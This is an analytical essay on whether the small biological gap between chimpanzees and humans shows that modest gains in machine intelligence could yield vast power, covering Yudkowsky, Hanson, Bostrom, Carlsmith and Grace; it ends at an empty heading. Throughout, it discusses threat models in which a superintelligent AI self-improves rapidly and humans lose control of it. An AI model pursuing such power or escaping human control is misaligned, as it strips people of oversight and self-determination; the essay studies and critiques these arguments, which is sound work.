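# The chimpanzee-to-human gap as evidence that small cognitive gains yield vast power

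## What the argument says and the facts it starts from

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six or seven million years ago. Humans now decide the future of chimpanzees, which have no comparable influence on human life. People clear or protect the forests where chimpanzees live, and decide whether to keep them in zoos and whether to breed them.

Several writers on artificial intelligence treat this contrast as evidence about machines. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The most common form of their reasoning, the returns argument, is that a small biological change brought humans vast power, so a further small gain in intelligence could do the same for a machine. Russell's version, the gorilla problem, is the question of whether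 humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines much more intelligent than they are.

### How far apart the two species are

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dated the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression* (Suntsova and Buzdin, 2020) gave 6.5 to 7.5 million years, and *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*, an earlier paper by the 2025 team, gave about 7 million. Animals with complex bodies have existed for more than 500 million years, so on any of these dates the two lines split within roughly the last one per cent of that time.

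The familiar statement that human and chimpanzee genomes are almost 99% alike comes from comparing single letters of DNA. Geneticists counted 35 million single-letter substitutions, a difference of about 1.23%, according to the review *What makes us human*. Insertions and deletions, stretches of DNA present in one species and missing from the other, add roughly 90 million letters, or about 3% of the genome. The complete sequences of 2025 raised the count again because they included repetitive regions that earlier comparisons had left out. Yoo and colleagues compared several pairs of ape species and found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of one genome does not line up one-to-one with the other, partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align. For humans and chimpanzees, the figure is 13.3% for gaps alone and up to 14.9% in total, according to *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), an explainer on the evolution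 website The Panda's Thumb.

The two numbers come from different ways of counting, so the larger one does not correct the smaller. The Panda's Thumb illustrates this with two sequences 60 letters long that differ by one substitution and one nine-letter insertion. They differ by 3.3% if each mutation is counted once, and by 16.7% if every letter in the gap is counted. The second method also inflates the differences within a species, putting chimpanzees up to 8.8% apart from one another and gorillas up to 13.8%. A measure that can place two gorillas as far apart as a human and a chimpanzee is a poor guide to differences between minds, so the 2025 figure weakens the argument less than its size suggests.

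Brains are where the sources seem to disagree most, since some authors call the human brain three times as large as a chimpanzee's and others four. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses four. That fits the round weights that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel gives in the volume *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), about 1.5 kg for a human and 400 g for a chimpanzee, a ratio of 3.75. The figure of three has several origins:

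- Some authors compare humans with great apes as a group, as *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* does. A gorilla's brain is about a third the size of a human's.
- Samples of human brains differ in weight. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, cites a group of men's brains averaging 1,509 g and a group of elderly women's averaging 1,291 g. Against 400 g, the first gives 3.8 and the second 3.2.
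- A human brain is also about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human body size, which is a different comparison that readers easily confuse with the first two.
- Counting neurons instead of grams gives three again: 86 billion in humans against 28 billion in chimpanzees.

The neuron counts deserve more caution than they usually get. Herculano-Houzel predicted the chimpanzee figure of 28 billion from the rule that relates brain size to neuron number in other primates, rather than from a count. The human figure of 86 billion is an average from four men, and Goriely calculates that so small a sample supports only a range of 73 to 99 billion. A different group used the same technique on five women's brains and counted 61 to 73 billion. Dividing these human ranges by the predicted chimpanzee figure gives a ratio between a little over two and three and a half. The ratio may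 be only two in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and reasoning. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the human cortex at about 16 billion neurons, and *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates 8 billion for chimpanzees.

### What the authors mean by their terms

Intelligence has two meanings in this literature. Yudkowsky defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is the ability to steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering, as a chess program steers a game toward winning positions. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, because a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which also finds good designs in many domains but takes far longer than human engineering. Carlsmith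 (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and cooperating, and expressly sets aside broader notions like "optimization power".

The step from intelligence to power is short on Yudkowsky's definition, because a highly intelligent agent is almost by definition one that gets its way, but on Carlsmith's it is an empirical claim that could turn out false. Carlsmith's cluster of abilities also includes communicating and cooperating, which other authors treat as alternatives to intelligence in explaining human success. Some, but by no means all, of the disagreement over chimpanzees is therefore about what "intelligence" means.

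Power here means the ability to change the world on a large scale as one intends, against resistance if necessary. As examples of what humans have done with it, Carlsmith gives the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, an enormous copper pit in Utah. For machines, he points to tasks that give power to whoever does them well: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and strategy in business, politics or war.

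A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described such a system as an "ultraintelligent machine" able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He added that designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Carlsmith's case for concern requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that confer power, and that can also plan and understand what power would gain them.

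Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky classifies possible takeoffs by a number, *k*, which he borrows from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. For AI, *k* stands for the return on cognitive work that a system puts back into improving cognition.

- With *k* below 1, each improvement buys a smaller one. If an amount of work *w* returns only log(*w*), growth levels off almost at once.
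- With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- With *k* far above 1, the first system to sustain its own improvement pulls away from everyone else quickly. This is a fast or "hard" takeoff.

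Nobody has measured *k* for AI in this general sense. People in the debate cite human evolution as one of the few pieces of evidence about it.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The biological difference between humans and chimpanzees is small.
2. The difference in power between the two species is vast.
3. The first difference caused the second by way of cognition: changes in the brain made humans better at thinking, and better thinking made them powerful.
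4. A comparable step above human cognition exists.
5. A machine could take that step, and power would follow.

Premises 1 to 3 are about the past, and premises 4 and 5 extend the pattern into the future. The argument extrapolates from one case. Yudkowsky concedes that the data are "unfortunately narrow", because all the most impressive returns on cognition come from a single species.

The usual support for premise 4 is a physical comparison of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs about two billion cycles. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, puts the difference at about ten million times. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These figures make it very likely that minds better than ours are possible. They do not establish that the next step up would add as much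 power as the last one did, which the word "comparable" requires.

### Small by which measure

Premise 1 looks secure if the difference is measured in single letters of DNA or evolutionary time. It is less secure if the difference is measured in the brain, because a few genetic changes can have large effects on how a brain grows. Geneticists have catalogued nearly 2,700 "human accelerated regions", stretches of DNA that stayed almost the same throughout mammalian evolution and then changed markedly in humans. Many of them act as switches that control when and where genes are active. Franchini and Pollard (2015), in *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, discuss an experiment on one such switch, which carries ten changes specific to humans. Boyd and colleagues bred mice in which either the human or the chimpanzee version controlled a gene involved in brain development. The mice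 with the human version grew a larger cortex. Franchini and Pollard thought the result suggestive but wanted more evidence, because the two groups of mice may have carried different numbers of copies of the inserted DNA, and Boyd and colleagues had not shown any effect on behaviour in adult animals.

If results of this kind hold up, the genetic difference is small, but the finished brains may still differ considerably. How much they differ is in dispute. Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain "a scaled-up primate brain", because it has the number of neurons expected in a primate brain of its size, divided between cortex and cerebellum in the usual proportion. She suggests that human cognitive abilities may come simply from having so many neurons. Yudkowsky, by contrast, holds that most of the difference is "almost certainly algorithmic", a matter of how the brain processes information. He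 argues that evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so it would have produced humans much sooner if enlargement were enough. Franchini and Pollard report differences in long-range connections and in the arrangement of cells in the cortex, which is evidence that more than scaling is involved. The evidence that neuron counts drive cognitive performance among primates is also weaker than Herculano-Houzel's account needs; *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* says that it "remains ambiguous".

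Measuring the gap by task performance gives another answer, which depends on the task. Yudkowsky's example of a concept that chimpanzees cannot represent at all is the number thirty-seven. On a test that required this concept, humans would show some ability and chimpanzees none, regardless of how similar their genomes are.

"Small" needs a unit, and for the returns argument the useful unit is whatever resource an AI developer would have to put in. Brain size bears on how much hardware a step requires, and evolutionary time bears on how long a blind search took to find it. A count of genetic differences bears only on how briefly the change could be written down. It is the weakest of the three as a guide to the resources needed, because a change that is short to describe can still be very hard to discover.

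### Returns and control

The comparison with chimpanzees supports two claims that writers often fail to distinguish. The first is that a modest improvement in cognition can yield a very large improvement in what an agent can do. The second is that a more intelligent species ends up deciding the fate of a less intelligent one.

Either claim could be true without the other. If the step from ape to human had been biologically enormous, the returns claim would lose its main evidence, but humans would still hold power over chimpanzees, and anyone building machines far more intelligent than people would have the same reason to worry. Russell's gorilla problem is of this second kind and does not need premise 1. Conversely, a small gain in machine intelligence might yield a great deal of new science and engineering while the people who built the machine stayed in charge of it.

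Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so a gap in intelligence is evidently not enough for control. Control must also require something else, perhaps crossing a threshold that only humans have crossed, or perhaps the technology and organisation that humans accumulated afterwards. He calls the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight", and he gives more weight to a different weakness, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will steer much of the process that produces AI.

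### Where the main positions part

Hardly anyone rejects premise 1 outright, though those who stress the reorganisation of the brain would say it holds only for genes and time. Critics can object to premise 2 that human control over other species has limits, and that its extent depends on whether it is measured by power, numbers or biomass.

Premise 3 draws the most sustained opposition. Researchers who study culture, such as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, attribute human power to knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations, and to cooperation among many individuals. Carlsmith grants that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Yudkowsky replies that intelligence and culture are linked as explanations, because only minds capable of science can accumulate it.

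Critics of premise 4 can accept everything before it. They can hold that the ability to accumulate knowledge, or to think about anything thinkable, is a threshold, and that a species benefits from crossing it only once. Yudkowsky sets out this objection and answers that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already. His village-idiot-to-Einstein scale, which places all humans close together with much room above them, illustrates premise 4.

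People who accept that superintelligence is possible may still resist the conclusion by disputing premise 5. Humans can design, test and restrict the machines they build, and can use other machines to help, whereas chimpanzees had no such options when humans appeared.

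## The case that small changes in brains brought large gains in power

Yudkowsky worked out the returns argument in late 2008, in a debate with Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley record in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that the two men argued the same themes again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky expected some AI to improve itself far beyond human ability on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", a phrase quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson also expected enormous change, but he modelled an economy that runs software copies of scanned human brains, so that anyone with more computers could have more skilled workers.

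Hanson's model varied only the number of minds, and Yudkowsky objected that a copied brain is no smarter than the original. He wrote in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees cannot replace one human. He later proposed a rough ranking in which adding more minds helps least, making minds larger or faster helps more, and designing them better helps most. After reading a draft of the 2013 paper, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible. That is fair, but Yudkowsky still thought the omission biased the forecast downwards.

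*Surprised by Brains* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, is a dialogue between two observers who have watched natural selection for billions of years and have never met an intelligent being. The sceptic sees no reason to expect much from hominids, the human line after its split from the chimpanzee line. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of the hominid genome, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. When a reader objected that this was only a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended."

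Hanson raised a more damaging objection in his comment on the dialogue. Chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind human brains, so humans kept the whole benefit, whereas people copy one another's inventions and leaders rarely stay far ahead. The gap between the species is therefore large partly because chimpanzees could not copy the human advantage, and not only because better brains bring large returns. This is a serious problem for the claim that one AI project could pull away from its rivals, but less so for the claim that AI could pull away from people, because, as Yudkowsky answered, a human cannot install an improved cortical algorithm.

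### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky called the disputed quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which he represents with the number *k*. The reinvestment can be in larger, faster or better-designed minds. He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor.

In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last pull it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The neutron multiplication factor, *k*, was 1.0006. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If "prompt" neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had produced the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.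 In a bomb, *k* is around 2.3.

The speed of the reaction depends on both how large each return is and how soon it arrives, so Yudkowsky's fast takeoff needs an AI that can rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He adds that he is not arguing by analogy. Fermi could predict when the pile would run by itself because he understood neutrons, and nobody understands cognitive algorithms comparably well.

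Yudkowsky gives the kind of experience that someone might cite for each of his three ranges of *k*. The case for *k* below 1 comes from computer science, where many problems require exponentially more computing for each step in performance. If a million units of work produce only the natural logarithm of a million, about 14 units, then adding those 14 to the next round raises the output by roughly a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In such a world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one would.

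Economic history supports a *k* slightly above 1. People have reinvested their discoveries for generations, growth has been roughly exponential, and a single AI would be a small addition to an economy of seven billion people. Yudkowsky replies that all this growth happened with the same kind of brain. Farming, science and computers made many things possible, but they never let anyone enlarge a brain or speed up its neurons.

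He bases his case for a *k* far above 1 on that reply and on human evolution, which he takes as evidence that better minds did not become exponentially harder to produce.

### Time and selection

If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than earlier ones. Yudkowsky puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking hominid, and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. He acknowledges that these milestones are arbitrary and that the first interval might have contained ten times as much cognitive improvement as the second. He replies, admittedly informally, that throat anatomy, tools, campfires and brain volumes seem to have advanced at a steady or moderately accelerating pace.

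Stronger selection could explain that pace even if improvements were getting harder. Once hominids competed mainly by wit, differences in brains would have had more effect on who left descendants, so selection on brains would have been stronger. Yudkowsky thinks this probably happened, but uses population genetics to argue that it can explain only so much. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of size *N*. For an advantage of 3% among 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or some 20,000 years. For an advantage of 0.3%, the chance is 0.6% and the time is more than 200,000 years. If the benefit of each new mutation had fallen steeply as brains became more sophisticated, their evolution would have almost stopped.

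This is a good argument against steeply diminishing returns, but it weakens the popular version of the case, which holds that a slight cognitive improvement took us to the Moon. Yudkowsky says that if selection on brains intensified, we should suspect that the cognitive gap between humans and chimpanzees is huge, and that a great deal of selection produced it at merely linear returns. On this reading, the improvement was large, though it evolved in a short time.

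He also argues from the absence of rivals. Only one species dominates by thinking, whereas millions are poisonous and none has taken over the "poison niche". The lack of a dominant poisonous species is what one would expect if the leader's progress slows and others catch up. The argument is weaker if humans once had close competitors. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), which questions how exceptional human intelligence is, raises the possibility that Earth once had at least two closely related species with human-like intelligence at the same time. If our ancestors displaced the others, their absence now is little evidence about the returns on better brains.

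### Size and energy

The improvement cannot have required more extra hardware than the growth of the brain provided. Yudkowsky recalls critics who dismissed superintelligence because they held that linear gains in intelligence always need exponentially more computing power. Hominids are a counterexample, since the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a brain a hundred times larger. Von Neumann is another, since he produced far more than twice the average scientific output with a brain less than twice the average size.

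Neither example shows that brain size alone makes a large difference. Some people have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent, so that much extra size cannot be enough for superintelligence. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian argues that there is very likely "a law of diminishing returns" to adding brain cells indefinitely. Yudkowsky can accept this, because he attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms.

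His most ingenious argument starts from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. Selection tends to balance energy use between the brain and the rest of the body. If an extra calorie does more for reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, individuals who use it for immunity leave more descendants, until an extra calorie adds about as much to reproduction in either place. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its existing work on 19%. The species could keep the saving and evolve a smaller brain, or it could use even more energy for thinking.

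Yudkowsky compares the growth of hominid brains to household lighting. When bulbs become more efficient, a household that already has all the light it wants will spend less on lighting. A household that had been economising may add so many lamps that its bill rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Hominids were like the second household, because their brains became more efficient and also grew. Yudkowsky infers that better thinking was still bringing more descendants, and that more neurons were still bringing better thinking. If either had stopped being true, the brain should have shrunk. Better thinking would bring no more descendants if, for example, the animal already outwitted deer well enough, and neurons saved in one part of the brain would not improve thinking if another part were the bottleneck.

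"Rising marginal returns" here means only that better algorithms made an additional neuron worth more than it had been under the old algorithms. How quickly the value of neurons falls as a brain of one fixed design gets bigger is a separate question, and Yudkowsky concedes that brain growth reveals "very little quantitatively" about it.

Brains may also have grown for reasons unrelated to algorithms. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) summarises two hypotheses of this kind. The anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that richer food allowed a smaller gut, which freed energy for the brain. Another hypothesis is that complicated social lives made larger brains worth having. More available energy or a greater need for thought would each produce a larger brain with no change in its design. Yudkowsky's argument then supports only the weaker conclusion that extra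 thinking continued to bring a net benefit while brains were growing.

That period seems to have ended. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. Yudkowsky concludes that very recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains. He considers it plausible that returns have levelled off sharply since then, either because cleverer people stopped having more children or because more neurons stopped adding much cleverness.

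### Descendants and power

All these returns are measured in surviving descendants, but the argument depends on returns in power. The two can differ, since von Neumann was exceptionally intelligent but had only one child. In *Whence Better Brains?*, Hanson suspects that people with high IQs gained large advantages only in the recent era of cheap energy. If so, nearly all the brain's evolution took place before intelligence brought its greatest rewards.

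Fitness can overstate the value of intelligence as well as understate it. The sceptic in *Surprised by Brains* suggests that brains grew through sexual selection, because mates preferred the clever. Yudkowsky granted in 2013 that, to the extent this happened, the evolutionary record exaggerates what better cognition would do for a machine. A suitor who is slightly cleverer than the competition may win everything, but slightly better cognition would not bring such a disproportionate reward to a machine working on how proteins fold.

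Klotz accepts that general intelligence gives "extraordinary instrumental power" but argues that its survival value is unproven, since horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000. *Are there simple changes to chimps*, which asks whether small changes could help animals build up culture, adds the objection that evolution was selecting for fitness, not for the usefulness that AI developers want.

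Other species add evidence about fitness but not about power. Klotz cites a 2007 study by Sol and colleagues, who found that birds with relatively larger brains die at lower rates, but no bird species has developed industry. There may also be a selection effect, since anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did.

Yudkowsky takes up that last problem with an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes far longer than that on average, the few who succeed will have opened the locks at scattered times, and the hardest locks will not have taken them noticeably longer than the others. By the same logic, the very unlikely steps in our own history should lie far apart, spread over billions of years. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to us are too short an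 interval to be a plausible candidate for such a step. This supports the claim that the last stretch was fairly easy for evolution, but it does not add cases from which anyone can estimate how much power a given improvement brings.

### When the mind does the improving

Evolution improved hominid brains, but *Australopithecus* could not study its own neurons and design better ones. An AI might be able to, and Yudkowsky's inference to machines depends on that difference. In *Hard Takeoff* he calls this kind of self-improvement folding the curve in on itself, and illustrates it with a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total returns are *y* = *mt*, which grow linearly. If the investor reinvests it, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the solution is the exponential *y* = e<sup>*mt*</sup>. He reasons that if steady pressure from evolution produced steady gains, a mind that uses its growing ability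 to improve itself should either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate beyond what people could keep up with. He thinks smooth growth on a human timescale is unlikely, because it would require a law of diminishing returns that was "exactly right".

One commenter pointed out that the equation can't be used to predict speed until somebody estimates *m*. At 2% a year, *y* doubles in 35 years, and at 2% a day it doubles in five weeks. We can't get a value of *m* for a machine from human evolution. In one intermediate pattern, the rate of improvement rises only with the square root of ability. Ability then grows as the square of time, so it never levels off, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

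AI also need not take over the work of building its successors all at once. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work of building the next AI to AI doing most of it. Because there are many stages in between, a gradual speed-up looks less like the narrow exception that Yudkowsky had in mind.

Yudkowsky connects biology with engineering by arguing that evolution is a poor designer. Freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things because the halfway stages are useless, while an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work backwards. He reasons that anything evolution found by blind search should therefore be easier for people who can plan. He would be astonished if an AI equal to *Homo erectus* took eighty years to build and the step from there to human level took another ninety, because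 evolution needed so much longer for the first part than for the second. He admits that the difficulty curve could have a different shape in engineering, but considers this unlikely. However, actual AI systems have not gained abilities in the order hominids did. They had language and scientific knowledge from early on, and still lack some things that hominids were good at, such as long-term memory.

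Yudkowsky explicitly assumes that the AI can do better computer science than its inventors, get large gains from computing power it already has or can quickly obtain, keep reinvesting those gains until it is far ahead of people, and turn its superior thinking into physical capability. The comparison with chimpanzees is some evidence for the last assumption, and perhaps for there being gains left to find. It provides no evidence for the first two, so that evidence has to come from AI research itself.

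### The statement of 2025

Yudkowsky restated the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's thesis as the claim that, by default, humans will build superhuman AI and lose control of it. The first chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power". The comparison with chimpanzees reappears in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the book's online supplement.

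The authors take the comparison as evidence of a "threshold effect". Adding a little more uranium to a reactor turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away, with no change in the underlying physics. Similarly, they argue, hominid brains grew slightly larger and slightly better at each step, and this produced a giant gap in ability. Humans have no extra "engineering" module, and the most visible anatomical difference between their brains and those of chimpanzees is size.

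The emphasis on size is a change from Yudkowsky's position in 2013, and his confidence has changed too. In *Hard Takeoff* he wrote that the gap only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because several million years leave time for a whole series of adaptations. Even that may be too strong, because one large jump in results is hard to tell apart from many ordinary steps that compounded.

Size alone does not seem to be what machines lack. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's language models grew from 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in about four years. In their view, this roughly thousandfold increase, compared with three- or fourfold for the brain, did not take AI "all the way". They do not know whether the human threshold involved communication, abstract concepts or a mixture of many factors, so they cannot say how close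 a machine is to an equivalent threshold. Some critics think there was only one such threshold.

The authors say that their main conclusion does not depend on a threshold or a fast takeoff. It requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They treat thresholds mainly as a reason to act early, since hominids took millions of years to get "halfway to the moon" and two days to finish the journey. Their argument can therefore hold despite most doubts about how quickly returns accumulate, provided that abilities well above the human level are possible.

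## The scale that puts the "village idiot" next to Einstein

Yudkowsky usually illustrates the room above human ability with a horizontal line. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he wrote that people normally imagine a scale from the village idiot to Einstein, because other humans are the only minds they deal with socially. His own line, which has no units, places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, with the two humans almost touching, and continues a long way to the right.

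He puts the two humans together because they share a brain design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so he thinks any genetic differences between them are "engine tweaks", and that a chimpanzee's design differs from theirs far more. Having these parts in common doesn't show that the chimpanzee is further away, since mice have them too, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Overcoming Bias. Better evidence is that the differences between humans and chimpanzees took far longer to evolve than those among living people.

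The scale is compatible with the returns argument, in which the step from chimpanzee to human is small. That step can be large compared with the differences among people and still be small compared with the difference in power between the species.

Bostrom reused the diagram in *Superintelligence* (2014), in his chapter on the speed of a takeoff. His caption predicts that building a machine as clever as the village idiot will almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it is much cleverer than any human. He made the same point in a 2015 talk, which Haas (2015) quotes in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* After many years of hard work, he said, AI reaches the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, "and a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the theoretical physicist.

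### Hofstadter's objection

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky had no reply at the time. In the essay he answers that the right of the scale belongs to things like a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. He admits that he got the idea from science fiction and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

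The point about planet-sized computers is a reply to the view that Einstein is near the limit of what any mind could do. Hofstadter may instead have meant that Einstein is further from the village idiot than the village idiot is from a chimpanzee, and the point about computers has no bearing on that claim.

Anna Salamon, commenting on the essay, pointed out an ambiguity that could explain the disagreement. The line could measure how much design effort it takes to build a mind, or how much that mind can accomplish. Salamon thought chimpanzees were obviously much further from humans than humans are from one another in design effort, but less obviously so in accomplishment, particularly technological invention. Yudkowsky called this a "fair point", though he doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his critics supposed.

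He also objected to measuring minds by their achievements. If someone locked one of two identical Einsteins in an asylum and let the other do physics, only the second would have a record of achievement. If a virus killed enough clever people to lower the whole distribution of intelligence by one standard deviation, the next generation would still have physicists, because universities would train the cleverest people available.

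Both examples show that achievement depends on opportunity as well as ability, but not that differences in ability are small. Physicists in the population with lowered ability might take much longer to discover general relativity, or never discover it.

### Room above and speed of crossing

Writers use the diagram to support two claims, first that minds far more capable than the best human are possible, and second that AI will pass quickly from weak to outstanding human performance. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) uses it to support the first claim, saying that Einstein is probably closer to the village idiot than to a superintelligence. Bostrom makes the second claim in his caption and his talk.

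Bostrom's own formula for takeoff speed shows why the first claim does not entail the second. He sets the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equal to *O*/*R*, where *O* is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system and *R*, which he calls recalcitrance, is how strongly the system resists improvement. The time needed to cross the human range is then

*T* = ∫ (*R*/*O*) d*I*,

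taken from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. The diagram shows that these two levels are close together compared with the whole line. It gives no information about *R* or *O*. If the human range covers 10 units of a line 1,000 units long, and each unit takes five years of work, AI will need fifty years to cross it, however much room lies beyond.

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) makes the same point with an invented numerical scale, on which chimpanzees score 30, the village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. With these positions fixed, a machine that reaches 60 in 2050 will match Einstein in 2120 if it gains two points a year, or in 2055 if it gains 28.

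The second claim does not entail the first either, because an AI could improve quickly from poor to excellent human performance and then stop improving. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, hypothesizes that AI research might run into "a kind of wall" of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. Computers would then be as clever as people, with faster access to more knowledge.

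A good argument on the other side is that humans are likely to be close to the minimum intelligence needed to start a technological civilisation. If less intelligent animals could have started one, our ancestors would probably have done so earlier. Brundage summarises Bostrom's version as saying that we are "simply the dumbest animals capable of building a global community". It would be a strange coincidence if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the highest possible. This supports the first claim without assuming anything about how quickly AI will improve.

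Yudkowsky also argued that people tend to regard everything below the human range as simply dumb, so they may overlook a machine's steady progress until it starts to talk or write science papers, and then experience it as a sudden jump. This is plausible, and as a participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, observed, it explains how people could mistake easy progress for hard progress, but it gives no reason to expect easy progress.

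Bostrom gave other reasons to expect sudden improvement. A machine that reached human level could read a whole library within weeks, and its owners could buy it far more computing power. A commenter in the same discussion asked why a machine able to read so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This is roughly what happened with language models. Their developers trained them on vast amounts of text while they were still far below human ability in most respects, which largely used up reading as a source of sudden improvement.

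### Broken parts and better designs

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts sees a more basic flaw in inferring fast progress from similar brains. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she argues that the cleverest humans may just have better copies of the same brain design that everyone else has.

Suppose you have a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. You are also building your own car, which is not yet as fast as the slowest of them. If your car reaches two miles an hour, that is no reason to expect it to match the fastest one soon. A slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which you could mend in an afternoon. Getting from the first car that moved at two miles an hour to a rocket car took about two centuries, because people had to invent everything that the broken rocket car already contains.

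Grace uses dead people as an extreme example. A dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, and AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that AI was about to pass the living. A reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and replied that the example was meant to show that brains can look alike in structure and still differ in what makes them work.

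Genetics gives a reason to expect people to differ widely in intelligence. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. The resulting variation depends on how often such mutations arise, how much harm they do and how strongly selection favours intelligence. None of these measures how hard it would be for an engineer to improve the design. People would therefore differ widely whether improvement was easy or hard, so the differences are little evidence either way. Grace allows for an exception if the harm done by a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

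The reader who objected about dead brains also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of one design. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI at any time is the best that people know how to build, and it would be odd for developers to have a good design but only broken examples of it. This reply is weaker than the rest of the argument, because AI developers often improve a system by training a similar design for longer, on more data or with more computing power. An unbroken system may therefore still have a good deal of unused potential, and variation among humans cannot show how much.

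Grace's argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. It also leaves the comparison between species mostly intact, because chimpanzees are not humans with broken parts. Grace told another reader, who thought chimpanzees were very close to humans in intelligence, that the distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human would seem to come from improvements in design. That distance is better evidence about the difficulty of design than the distance from the village idiot to Einstein.

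### Why the human range might be wide

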